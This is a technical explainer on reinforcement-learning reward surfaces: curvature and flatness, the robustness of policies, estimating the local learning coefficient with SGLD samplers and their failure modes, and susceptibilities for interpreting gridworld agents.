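Some jaggedness belongs to the reward surface itself rather than to sampling error. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) studied simulated robots with deterministic policies, deterministic physics and one fixed starting state, so each setting of the policy's parameters had exactly one return. The return still jumped sharply between nearby settings.

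Researchers measured how one more training update would change a policy's return. For each of 600 policies from three algorithms (PPO, TD3 and SAC), they made 1,000 separate updates from the same starting parameters, each with different training data, and recorded the resulting returns. Policies with similar average returns differed widely in how much their returns varied. For many policies, up to roughly 10 per cent of updates cut the return to less than half its most common value.

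Rahn and colleagues paired successful and failing policies from the same neighbourhood and found that the failures were sudden. Both policies collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a misstep. The simulated walker then fell over, which ended the episode. The simulated cheetah got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered. One pair of hopping policies had similar returns but different gaits. The policy in a rough neighbourhood was sometimes faster but unstable, while the other hopped upright and steadily.

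This seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Ilyas and colleagues that the true return surface became fairly smooth once they averaged enough trajectories. However, their agents sampled actions from a distribution, and averaging over random actions smooths sharp edges in the surface. A plot of a policy with its randomness switched off may therefore show cliffs that its training objective did not have.

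Rahn and colleagues also drew straight lines between pairs of policies and measured how often the return collapsed along the way. It often collapsed between policies from different training runs, but there was almost no drop on average between policies from the same run, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated them. The researchers conjecture that each run specialises in one family of behaviours. They also found that rejecting updates that worsened the lower tail of returns made policies more stable within 40 gradient steps. This test takes a lot of computation because every proposed update needs its own sample of further updates and episodes, so *Moments Matter* (2026) looks for a substitute that takes less.

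In some environments the surface may be too rough to have a curvature. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang et al., 2023) analyses this with tools from chaos theory. A tiny change to the policy may alter the trajectory by an amount that grows by a factor k at each step, while discounting multiplies the effect on the return by γ per step. If kγ is greater than 1, later steps contribute more and more to the slope, and over an endless episode the slope need not exist. With γ = 0.99, growth of just over 1 per cent per step is enough for this. In a finite episode the slope may exist but be so large, and hold over so short a distance, that it is useless for predicting the effect of an ordinary update.

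### The Hessian of the expected return

Where the surface is smooth, the *Hessian* H, the matrix of all second derivatives, describes its curvature at a point. The curvature along a unit direction d is dᵀHd, and its maximum and minimum over all directions are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of H.

The gradient came from the identity ∇q = q ∇log q. Differentiating once more gives the Hessian of the return:

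∇²R(w) = E[ r(τ) ( ∇log q_w(τ) ∇log q_w(τ)ᵀ + ∇²log q_w(τ) ) ].

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the Hessian is

−E[ ∇²log p_w(y | x) ], with (x, y) drawn from a fixed dataset.

Unlike the classifier's formula, the return's Hessian has a reward weight and a product of gradients. The product appears because changing w also changes which trajectories the agent produces. Since ∇log q is a sum over steps, the product multiplies the gradient at each step by the gradient at every other step, so it links separate decisions. In Nota and Thomas's two-step problem, where the return is p₁p₂, the product term is the only reason the benefit of raising p₁ depends on p₂.

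The curvature shouldn't be attributed to either term alone, because subtracting a constant from all returns changes both terms but not their sum. The sum stays the same because the two terms would cancel exactly if every trajectory had the same return. In the two-armed bandit at θ = 5, the product term is 0.00004 and the other term is −0.0066. Subtracting 1 from every return makes the product term −0.0066 and the other term 0.00004, so the curvature is still −0.0066.

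The bandit also shows that curvature can change sign. The regret's second derivative is 0.0066 at θ = 5 and −0.0066 at θ = −5, and the regret curves upwards only where the policy is better than chance. For a supervised learner with the same single parameter, the cross-entropy loss has a second derivative of 0.0066 at both points and curves upwards everywhere.

Writing out the full matrix is impractical for a network with many parameters, but its value along a chosen direction is easy to estimate. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, step a distance α both ways along a random unit direction d and compare the returns with the one in the middle. If the surface is roughly quadratic,

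R(w + αd) − R(w − αd) = 2α ∇R(w)ᵀd,

R(w + αd) + R(w − αd) − 2R(w) = α² dᵀHd.

To measure the slope and curvature of a reward surface at a point, researchers can move the policy's parameters a small, equal distance in opposite directions and record the change in return each way. The difference between the two changes indicates the slope along that line, and their sum indicates the curvature. Repeating this in many random directions gives a spread of curvatures, which can suggest whether the point is a peak, a saddle or part of a flat region.

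Noise affects the curvature estimate more than a plot of heights because calculating the curvature requires dividing the last equation by α². With the earlier standard deviation of 0.4, 12,800 episodes at each of the three points and α = 0.1, the standard error of the curvature is about 0.87. Halving α multiplies the error by four, so keeping the same precision takes 16 times as many episodes. A larger α reduces the noise, but the surface may not be quadratic over the larger distance.

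### Flatness, entropy and robustness

Ahmed and colleagues used these tools to study why it often helps to keep a policy random during training. They began with a 5 by 5 grid that had a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another, and computed the gradient exactly. About a quarter of the starting points still led to the worse reward, so noisy gradients could not have been the only problem. The return around that solution was almost flat, with a valley between it and the better one. Adding an entropy bonus and reducing it over training removed these failures.

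They then varied σ, the standard deviation of the random part of the action, for MuJoCo robots with linear policies. For Hopper and Walker2d, the best learning rate was ten times larger at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.1, and policies trained with more randomness ended with 2 to 8 times the reward. At one poor Hopper solution, the reward surface curved downwards along about 85 per cent of random directions when the policy was deterministic. At σ = 1, nearly all the measured curvatures were too small to distinguish from noise. In HalfCheetah, changing σ had little effect on either the surface or the final reward. Whether randomness smooths the surface therefore depends on the environment, and the researchers note that they would have reached a different conclusion if they had tested only Hopper and Walker2d.

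Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, make the most direct claim about the benefit of flatness, which is that it makes a policy robust to changes in its actions. They call a maximum flat with radius E if no parameter change of length up to E alters the expected return, and a policy robust with radius Δ if adding a shift of length up to Δ to its actions never alters the return. Their proof considers a policy that adds Gaussian noise of fixed size to a mean action. A small parameter change ε shifts the mean action by about Jε, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the mean action with respect to the parameters. At a flat maximum, no ε of length up to E changes the return, so the corresponding shifts Jε don't change it either. Lee and Yoon conclude that the policy is robust to action shifts up to about ‖J‖E.

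The argument covers only shifts that some parameter change can produce. A gust of wind may push the robot's actions in a way that no small change to the network would. The norm ‖J‖ gives the largest shift that parameter changes can cause, but a guarantee needs the radius within which they can cause every shift. If J has full row rank, that radius for a single state is E times the smallest singular value of J. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds the full-rank assumption to its version of the theorem and allows the return to drop by a small tolerance. A problem remains because a disturbance can differ from state to state, while one parameter change has to produce all the shifts at once.

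Lee and Yoon compare ordinary PPO with PPO plus *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM). At each update, SAM moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original parameters. The table shows the results for two disturbances, with five training runs per method.

| | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
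| Largest Hessian eigenvalue, PPO | 131 | 7,240 | 15,193 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue, with SAM | 81 | 272 | 276 |
| Return lost to action noise, PPO | 1,750 of 3,217 | 4,276 of 4,883 | 3,289 of 4,758 |
| Return lost to action noise, with SAM | 1,454 of 3,766 | 3,096 of 5,129 | 1,574 of 6,523 |
| Return lost with a 20% heavier torso, PPO | 1,659 of 3,215 | 4,175 of 4,957 | 972 of 4,837 |
| Return lost with a 20% heavier torso, with SAM | none | none | 352 of 6,562 |

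The agents trained with SAM had flatter reward surfaces and were more robust in all three environments. Under action noise, the disturbance closest to the one in the theorem, the robots whose eigenvalue shrank most also had the largest proportional reduction in lost reward. This pattern did not hold for the heavier torso, where Hopper's surface became only slightly flatter but the robot no longer lost any reward.

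The experiments covered only three robots, and SAM also improved the return without any disturbance, so something other than flatness may have made these agents more robust. A rival method that trains against an adversary was nearly unaffected by the heavier torso on Hopper and Walker2d. Lee and Yoon do not report curvature for this method, which would have helped show whether robust policies are flat in general. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) has since applied SAM to reinforcement learning of language models.

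Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study flatness using the *Fisher information*, which measures how much a policy's action distribution changes when its parameters change. They trained PPO agents to control chaotic systems, with ten agents at each of five levels of entropy bonus, then added noise to the agents' observations. They report that the bonus is related to robustness, and that complexity measures such as weight norms and the trace of the Fisher matrix can describe this relationship.

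The Fisher trace takes less computation than the Hessian because it needs no rewards, but for the same reason it can't distinguish a change of action that ruins the episode from a harmless one. It also depends on entropy by definition, so some of the association between high entropy and low Fisher information is automatic. For a Gaussian policy, doubling the standard deviation of the actions divides the trace for the mean network by four, even if that network doesn't change.

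Another option is to measure directly how far a policy's parameters can move before it fails. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) perturbs 64 copies of a policy and finds the distance at which half of them no longer solve the task. This distance was 2.2 to 5.7 times larger for policies trained by evolution strategies, which search by trying random parameter changes, than for those trained by PPO, depending on the definition of failure.

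### The rescaling objection

In 2017, Dinh and colleagues pointed out that flatness can change even when the network's function does not. For example, the ReLU rescaling described earlier changes the curvature of the surface around the weights without changing the policy.

The function −(1 − xy)², which Ahmed and colleagues use as an illustration, shows how large the effect can be. Let this function be the return, where x is a weight into a unit and y is a weight out of it. Every point with xy = 1 is a maximum and gives the same policy. The sharpest curvature at such a point is −2(x² + y²), which is −4 at x = y = 1 and about −200 at x = 10, y = 0.1, so the same policy can have arbitrarily sharp curvature depending on the weights.

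Filter normalisation fixes the problem in this case. Each filter has one weight, so the directions become (±x, ±y) and a step changes each weight by a fixed percentage. At every point with xy = 1, the curvature is then −8 if the two signs agree and 0 if they differ. In larger networks, ignoring biases, normalisation also cancels the effect of multiplying all of one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's weights by the same constant.

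The normalisation does not fully cancel the rescaling of a single unit. The unit has one outgoing weight in each filter of the next layer, but the normalisation uses the length of the whole filter. If the unit's output grows a hundredfold and its outgoing weights shrink to match, a random step still changes those weights by about as much as before, and the change has a hundred times the effect.

Normalising a plot's axes also does not correct for the effect of weight scale on a Hessian eigenvalue computed in the original parameters. Lee and Yoon's networks used tanh units, which do not have the exact ReLU symmetry, so the objection does not apply to them in its simplest form. Their eigenvalues still depend on the size of the weights, however, and part of the fall from 15,193 to 276 could reflect a difference in scale. Their theorem multiplies the flat radius by the Jacobian, which corrects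 for this. In the example above, suppose the mean action is xy and the return may drop by a small fixed tolerance. Moving to x = 10, y = 0.1 makes the flat radius about seven times smaller and the Jacobian about seven times larger. Their product stays the same, as it should for the same policy.

A policy can also become flat by becoming more certain. The bandit's curvature falls from 0.0066 at θ = 5 to 0.000045 at θ = 10, while the probability of choosing the right arm rises only from 0.993 to 0.99995. Because the policy itself changes here, correcting for symmetry would not remove the effect. Comparing the flatness of two softmax policies therefore requires checking how close each one is to deterministic.

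### What a two-dimensional slice cannot show

A plot along two random directions shows very little about the steepest direction. The curvature along a random unit direction equals, on average, the mean of the Hessian's eigenvalues. If a network has 10,000 parameters and the return is flat in every direction except one, where the curvature is −1,000, a random slice will typically show a curvature around −0.1. The plot would look flat even though an update along the steep direction could destroy the policy's performance. Ahmed and colleagues found that the extreme curvatures in their samples came close to the extreme eigenvalues, but their models had only hundreds of parameters. They warn that random sampling is likely to miss important directions in larger models.

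Flat directions are just as hard to see. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 directions are curved and the other 9,900 are exactly flat. Almost every random direction contains a little of the curved ones, so almost every slice shows a rounded peak, and none shows that the network's parameters can change in 9,900 independent directions without changing the return. A drop in return along the straight line between two good policies does not prove that they lie on separate peaks, since a curved path between them may avoid the drop.

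The vertical axis of a reward surface shows how much return a policy earns, but not how it behaves. In CoinRun, a network that seeks the coin and one that simply runs right could have equally high and smooth peaks when return is measured on the training levels.

Neither a slice nor the Hessian reliably shows how many directions a policy can change in without lowering its return. The second derivative at the peak is zero both when the return falls with the fourth power of the distance from the peak and when it does not fall. The local learning coefficient distinguishes these two cases.

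## Estimating the local learning coefficient of a policy

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how quickly the volume of nearly-as-good parameters around a checkpoint shrinks as the allowed increase in regret gets smaller. Let w* be a checkpoint at a local minimum of regret, and let V(ε) be the volume of parameters near w* whose regret is at most ε higher than at w*. For small ε, V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the LLC. When regret is a sum of separate terms, one for each direction, each direction in which it grows quadratically adds 1/2 to λ, each direction in which it grows as the fourth power of distance adds 1/4, and each flat direction adds nothing. The LLC of a network with d parameters is therefore at most d/2, and a lower value means a simpler solution.

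Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a large network, because randomly chosen points almost never land in the region. Researchers instead estimate λ from an average that a sampler can compute.

### From a volume to an average

Give every parameter setting near w* the weight exp(−nβx), where x = G(w) − G(w*) is its excess regret and nβ is a large positive number. These weights define the generalized posterior, a probability distribution over parameters that favours low regret. Since the volume up to excess regret x grows like x^λ, the volume in a thin shell at x is proportional to x^(λ−1). The average excess regret is then

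E[x] = ∫ x^λ e^(−nβx) dx / ∫ x^(λ−1) e^(−nβx) dx = λ / (nβ).

Multiplying by nβ gives the estimator:

λ̂ = nβ ( E[G(w)] − G(w*) ).

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced this estimator, with the training loss in place of G, for supervised networks. Elliott and colleagues prove that a version of the estimator converges to the LLC for regret, under conditions on the environment and the minimum.

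In the simplest case, regret is hw²/2 along a single direction w, and w* = 0. The posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh), so the average regret is 1/(2nβ) and the estimate is 1/2 for any curvature h. The rescaling objection to Hessian eigenvalues therefore does not apply to the exact LLC, which Lau and colleagues prove is unchanged by any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

### Tempering and the pull towards the checkpoint

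In the theory, n is the number of trajectories used to measure regret and β is an inverse temperature. A β below 1 flattens the posterior, which is known as tempering. Lau and colleagues use β = 1/log n. As n grows, nβ must grow so that the posterior concentrates near the minimum, but β should shrink to limit the effect of noise. In Elliott and colleagues' analysis, the gap between measured and true regret contributes an error of order √β.

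A sampler that plays new episodes at every step has no fixed dataset, so only the product nβ matters. Elliott and colleagues set nβ to 1,000, the value that β = 1/log n would give for about 9,100 trajectories. At this setting, if the LLC is 50, the sampler should visit parameters whose regret is on average 0.05 higher than the checkpoint's.

The definition also restricts the average to a neighbourhood of w*, and a hard boundary is awkward to enforce in a sampler. Lau and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian pull towards the checkpoint, so the distribution becomes proportional to

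exp( −nβ G(w) − (s/2) ‖w − w*‖² ),

where s is the localization strength.

The pull biases the estimate. In the example with curvature h, the direction now contributes

(1/2) × nβh / (nβh + s)

instead of 1/2. With nβ = 1,000 and the strength of 200 that Elliott and colleagues use, a direction with curvature 2 keeps 91 per cent of its contribution, one with curvature 0.2 keeps half, and one with curvature 0.02 keeps 9 per cent. The estimate is therefore closer to a count of the directions steeper than about 0.2 than to the exact LLC. It also depends on h again, so rescaling a network's weights can change the estimate even though it can't change the LLC.

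### The sampler

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, draws approximate samples from such a distribution by adding noise to gradient steps. For a policy, one step goes as follows:

1. Play a batch of new episodes with the current parameters w.
2. Estimate the policy gradient ∇R(w) from them, which is minus the gradient of regret.
3. Move to

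w + (δ/2) [ nβ ∇R(w) + s (w* − w) ] + √δ ξ,

where δ is the step size and ξ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers.

The first term in the bracket is an ordinary training update, and the second is the pull. The noise is scaled so that, in the limit of very small steps, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior weight. The chain starts at w*, and its regret normally rises before levelling off. The researcher discards the steps where regret is still rising (the burn-in), averages the regret over the remaining steps, subtracts the regret at w*, and multiplies by nβ.

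A fixed step size leaves some bias even on simple convex problems, and Elliott and colleagues list the size of this bias as an open question. They ran a preconditioned version of the algorithm, which divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so steps are smaller for parameters with steeper gradients.

### Why every step needs new episodes

Playing one large batch of episodes with the checkpoint and reusing it for the whole chain would take far less computation. Each episode would then need an importance weight, the product, over all its steps, of the new policy's action probability divided by the checkpoint's.

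Each ratio averages 1, so the reweighted gradient is correct on average, but its variance can be very large. Suppose the square of each ratio averages 1.05. If two actions were equally likely, this would mean their probabilities shifted from 50–50 to about 61–39. Over the 64 steps of a full episode in the cheese grid, the mean square of the product is 1.05^64, or about 22.7. A batch of 4,800 old episodes would then give about as precise an estimate as 210 new ones. If the squared ratio averages 1.10 instead, the mean square is about 446, and the batch is equivalent to about 11 new episodes. The variance grows less over short episodes. A mouse that takes the shortest path needs at most 20 moves, and 1.05^20 is about 2.7.

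Well-trained policies cause a different problem because they're nearly deterministic. If the checkpoint takes some action with probability 0.001 and the perturbed policy takes it with probability 0.1, the squared ratio averages about 10.8 for that step alone. Most old batches would contain few examples of the action, even though the perturbed policy's regret may depend mainly on what happens after it.

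When each policy plays its own episodes, every ratio is 1 and the problem disappears. Elliott and colleagues sample this way because it typically has lower variance. Both methods give the same gradient on average.

### Settings and cost

The table compares the settings for the cheese grid with those Lau and colleagues used for ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset.

| | Policy, Elliott and colleagues | Classifier, Lau and colleagues |
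|---|---|---|
| Function | Regret | Cross-entropy |
| Steps per chain | 6,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 |
| Data per step | 4,800 new episodes | 2,048 images from a fixed set |
| Localization strength s | 200 | 1 |
| nβ | 1,000 | About 4,600, for 50,000 images |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The policy and the classifier differ most in the strength of the pull toward the trained parameters. The curvature at which a direction loses half its contribution to the estimate, s/(nβ), is 0.2 for the policy and about 0.0002 for the classifier. These thresholds are not strictly comparable, because regret and cross-entropy have different scales, but the policy's sampler is clearly held much more tightly. The learning rates aren't comparable either, because preconditioning changes the actual step sizes.

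Elliott and colleagues ran five chains per checkpoint instead of the four standard in supervised work, because average regret varies more between chains than average loss does. Each chain took about an hour on an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card, so one checkpoint took about 5 GPU hours. A whole training run took about 3 hours on the previous generation of the same card. The five chains together play 144 million episodes, or up to 9.2 billion moves if every episode runs to the time limit, compared with 5 billion moves in training. They made estimates at 18 checkpoints in each of 25 runs, which takes more than 2,000 GPU hours.

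### Three ways a chain goes wrong

Elliott and colleagues chose their settings to make the chains long enough for average regret to converge while avoiding three failures.

| Failure | Settings that favour it | Sign in the chain | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sampler trains the model | Weak pull, high nβ, low learning rate | Regret spends much of the time below the checkpoint's | Too low, often negative |
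| The sampler drifts to generic policies | Weak pull, low nβ, high learning rate | Regret levels off near that of an untrained policy | Reflects the checkpoint's score instead of its surroundings |
| The sampler barely moves | Strong pull, low nβ | Regret stays within noise of the checkpoint's | Close to zero and mostly noise |

The first failure happens because the gradient term is a training update. If the checkpoint is not quite at a minimum, a chain with little noise continues the training run. This is most likely with checkpoints from the middle of training. It cannot happen with a perfect policy, since no parameters have lower regret. Lau and colleagues found the same problem in supervised networks and suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull toward the checkpoint, but with any of these the chain may explore too little.

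The second failure is worse for regret than for cross-entropy because regret is bounded. In the cheese grid, with γ = 0.98 and the cheese placed at random in 60 per cent of episodes, a mouse that never reaches the cheese has a regret of about 0.86. With nβ = 1,000, a useless policy has e^−860 times the weight of a perfect one. Since e^860 is about 2^1240, a region of useless policies outweighs the region around the perfect policy if it is twice as wide in more than about 1,240 of the roughly 200,000 directions in parameter space. Without the pull or some other limit on the parameters, the total weight would be infinite.

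Once the chain is among bad policies, little pushes it back towards better parameters, because regret is nearly flat there, as in the bandit example. A cross-entropy loss would keep pushing it back.

Bounded regret also makes the failure hard to detect. A chain that has settled among useless policies has flat regret, and a flat trace is the usual sign that a chain has converged. In supervised work, a chain that has blown up often gives an LLC estimate far above the theoretical maximum of d/2. That check can't work in the cheese grid, where d/2 is about 100,000 but λ̂ can't exceed 1,000 × 0.86 = 860 whatever the sampler does.

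The estimates can come close enough to this ceiling for it to matter. Elliott and colleagues report a mean of about 329 for policies that head straight for the cheese. By the formula, the sampled policies averaged 0.33 more regret than the checkpoint, which is 38 per cent of the way to the regret of a policy that never finds the cheese. The derivation assumes a small excess regret, and this is not small. The same average could also come from a chain in which every policy was somewhat worse or from one in which a third of the policies were useless, so the individual traces need checking.

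Noise causes the third failure. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average over 4,800 episodes has a standard error of 0.006, and multiplying by nβ turns that into an error of about 6 in λ̂. Averaging over a long chain reduces this error in the sampled regrets but not in the regret at w*, which enters the formula once and therefore needs its own large batch of episodes or an exact calculation.

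Lau and colleagues also check the step size using an acceptance probability. An exact relative of SGLD accepts or rejects each move with this probability to correct for numerical error. They compute the probability but never reject a move, and they aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower average means that the steps are too large. (Their appendix recommends increasing the step in that case, which contradicts its own explanation.) The check is hard to apply to policies because the probability depends on the exponential of a difference in nβG, and with 4,800 episodes at each point that difference has an error of about 8. The check would need exact regret, which is available only in small environments.

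### How accurate the samplers are

To test a sampler's accuracy, researchers need networks whose LLC they can calculate. Deep linear networks are the main example. They multiply the input by several matrices, with no nonlinear units between them. The result is a linear function that many combinations of matrices can produce, so the loss surface is highly degenerate. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for these networks' global learning coefficient, the smallest LLC among all optimal parameters.

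Lau and colleagues generated 545 random deep linear networks with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters, and ran plain SGLD at an optimal parameter setting of each. The estimates stayed close to the theoretical values at every size. They remained accurate at parameters found by training, the usual case in practice. Larger networks needed smaller steps and longer chains, with the step size falling from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ and the number of steps rising from 10,000 to 50,000.

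This test gives only a lower bound on the correct LLC, because the formula gives the smallest LLC among all optimal parameters, whereas the researchers measured at randomly chosen ones. To test against exact values, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, constructed optimal parameters whose own LLC they could calculate. They built the most degenerate ones in networks of about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, and more typical ones in networks of up to about 10,000, where the calculation is still feasible.

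Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers, using one chain for each estimate. Every sampler had an average error close to zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. The two samplers that adapt the step for each parameter, modelled on the RMSProp and Adam optimisers, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version because its failures are easier to notice. When the step is too large, its loss trace spikes and its estimates jump to orders of magnitude above d/2, whereas the Adam version gets worse gradually. They saw similar advantages over plain SGLD on a small language model, where they could compare only stability because the true LLC is unknown.

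This supports using preconditioned SGLD, but failure may be harder to notice with policies. Because regret is bounded, estimates cannot be far above d/2, so the main obvious sign of failure is numerical breakdown.

The errors also depended on the type of minimum. Plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate parameters and was accurate at typical ones, while the two adaptive samplers overestimated it at typical parameters. If the same biases apply within one training run, each sampler would put a simple checkpoint and a complex one in the right order but exaggerate the difference between them.

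Neither benchmark includes a policy or a regret function, and deep linear networks lack some kinds of degeneracy that other networks can have. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the standard convergence proofs for SGLD do not cover deep linear networks with two or more layers, because the gradient grows faster than the proofs allow. They describe the samplers' accuracy as an empirical finding that still lacks an explanation.

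### What a biased estimate can still show

An estimate that is wrong by the same factor everywhere still ranks checkpoints correctly and still jumps when the LLC does, which is enough for many uses. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore also measured how often each sampler ranked a pair of networks correctly, and the adaptive samplers again did better over a wider range of step sizes. Lau and colleagues recommend comparing relative values between similar models when the true LLC is unknown. They choose the sampler's settings in a calibration run and then keep them fixed for every checkpoint in the experiment. For policies, the discount factor and start distribution used in the estimate also have to stay fixed.

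The absolute value of an estimate means much less, because it also depends on nβ, the pull and the step size. A policy with an estimate of 329 doesn't have 658 curved directions, and it isn't necessarily twice as complex as a policy with an estimate of 165. For the same reason, estimates from different environments can't be compared.

A jump is also weak evidence if the sampler has drifted to generic policies, because λ̂ is then nβ times the difference between the generic regret and the checkpoint's regret. Every fall in regret during training would produce a matching rise in λ̂, even if the surface around the checkpoints had not changed. Two observations by Elliott and colleagues count against complete drift in their experiments. Complete drift would make the estimates a linear function of regret, but they rejected a linear relationship across 23 training runs (p ≈ 0.0001). Their estimates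 also fell late in training while regret hardly changed. Partial drift remains possible, and changing nβ would help to detect it. Doubling nβ should halve the excess regret and leave λ̂ about the same if λ̂ reflects the LLC, but it would double λ̂ if the chain stays among generic policies.

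## Measuring how an agent responds to changes in its reward or environment

The LLC is a single number for a whole network on a whole task, so it does not show which layers matter in which situations, or whether two equally good agents handle the same situation differently. *Susceptibilities* give that kind of detail. A susceptibility is the rate at which an average over the posterior changes when the task changes slightly, for instance when one starting position becomes a little more common. The term comes from physics, where it describes how strongly a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) developed the method for language models, and *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended it to policies.

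### Why the response is a covariance

Let L(w) be a network's average loss on its training data and L′(w) its average loss on some other data, such as legal text. If a share h of the training data now comes from the other source, the loss becomes

L_h(w) = (1 − h) L(w) + h L′(w) = L(w) + h ΔL(w), where ΔL = L′ − L.

The posterior weight of w is proportional to exp(−nβL(w)) times a prior. The new data multiply this weight by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), which is about 1 − nβhΔL(w) when h is small. An *observable* is any function O(w) of the parameters, and ⟨O⟩ is its posterior average. After the change, the average is

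⟨O⟩_h ≈ (⟨O⟩ − nβh⟨OΔL⟩) / (1 − nβh⟨ΔL⟩) ≈ ⟨O⟩ − nβh(⟨OΔL⟩ − ⟨O⟩⟨ΔL⟩).

The last bracket is the covariance of O and ΔL. Baker and colleagues divide the rate of change by nβ, so their susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) d⟨O⟩_h/dh at h = 0, which equals −Cov(O, ΔL).

The right-hand side contains only averages over the original posterior, so researchers can use one set of samples to calculate the response to thousands of changes without retraining the network.

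### What can change in a reinforcement learning problem

For policies, the posterior uses regret in place of the loss, as in Elliott and colleagues' earlier work. Researchers can vary the task's start distribution, its reward or the rules for how the environment responds to actions, since an agent has no fixed dataset to reweight.

The start distribution is the simplest to perturb. If a share h of episodes now starts from a different distribution, with regret G′(w), the new regret is a mixture, as it was for corner and random cheese placements:

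G_h(w) = (1 − h) G(w) + h G′(w), apart from a constant.

The perturbation is therefore the difference of the two regrets:

ΔG(w) = G′(w) − G(w), and χ = −Cov(O, G′ − G).

We can put extra weight on one state s by setting G′ to the regret of episodes that start there, V*(s) − V_w(s). The best attainable return, V*(s), is constant, so it drops out of the covariance and the calculation does not require it.

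A change in reward works in almost the same way. If each step's reward increases by h times some function ρ, the return increases by h times the expected discounted sum of ρ, and ΔG is minus that sum. But a new reward can also move the optimum. If a second piece of cheese appears in the grid, a policy that was optimal may no longer be at a minimum of regret, in which case the susceptibility no longer describes the shape of the surface around a minimum.

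The effect of changing the environment's rules is harder to calculate because the probability of a trajectory includes a transition probability for every step. This makes regret a polynomial in h rather than linear, and the calculation requires knowing the rules. Elliott and colleagues set out the theory for all three kinds of change, but their experiments varied only the start distribution.

### A toy with four samples

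Suppose the mouse starts below the cheese in half the episodes (A) and above it in the other half (B). The checkpoint is perfect, and the sampler has returned four nearby parameter settings.

| Sample | Regret from A | Regret from B | Overall regret G | ΔG towards B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
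| Average | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Let the observable be the overall regret. The average of G × ΔG is 0.0051, so

χ = −(0.0051 − 0.07 × 0.05) = −0.0016.

For a shift towards A, every ΔG changes sign and χ is +0.0016. The susceptibility towards B is negative because samples that do badly overall do especially badly from B. Making B more common takes weight away from those samples and lowers the average of G.

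With nβ = 1,000 and h = 0.01, which raises B's share of episodes from 50 to 50.5 per cent, the linear formula predicts a change of 1,000 × 0.01 × (−0.0016) = −0.016. This would lower the average regret from 0.07 to 0.054, close to the 0.0538 given by reweighting the four samples exactly. At the same nβ, the formula fails for h = 0.1, which raises B's share only to 55 per cent. It predicts an average of −0.09, which is impossible because regret cannot be negative. Exact reweighting puts nearly all the weight on the first sample and gives 0.001.

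### One component at a time

To estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) of part of a network, researchers freeze all the other parameters at their trained values and let the sampler change only that part. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure to study attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between positions in the text.

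Elliott and colleagues ran this measurement on policies. They divide each mouse network into six components: three convolutional blocks that process the image of the grid, two fully connected layers, and a final layer that produces the action probabilities. With the cheese at random in 60 per cent of episodes (α = 0.6) and in the corner otherwise, training usually goes through three phases:

1. The mouse ignores what it sees and moves up or left with equal probability.
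2. It heads for the top-left corner and collects the cheese if a shortest path passes through it.
3. It goes straight to the cheese wherever it is.

In phase 1, the last two layers had the largest component LLCs. In phase 2, when the mouse first needed to use the image, the convolutional blocks had the largest. This is expected if the measure works, because changing how a network processes an image hardly matters while its policy does not depend on the image.

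The component LLCs do not add up to the LLC of the whole network. If the regret is (1 − xy)², then at x = y = 1 each weight on its own has an LLC of 1/2. The pair also has an LLC of 1/2, because x can grow while y shrinks without changing the regret.

Component susceptibilities use the same freezing. The observable is the rise in loss or regret above the checkpoint's when only one component moves. Baker and colleagues calculated these susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of a language model with 3 million parameters, perturbing the data towards one predicted token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They used 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and applied principal component analysis to find the main patterns in the resulting table. The largest pattern accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variance in each layer and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their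 ends. The second largest separated the induction circuit, a group of heads that continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text, from the other heads. This happened in all four training runs. However, this second pattern accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variance, and the researchers could recognise the circuit because earlier work had identified its heads.

### What a component susceptibility measures

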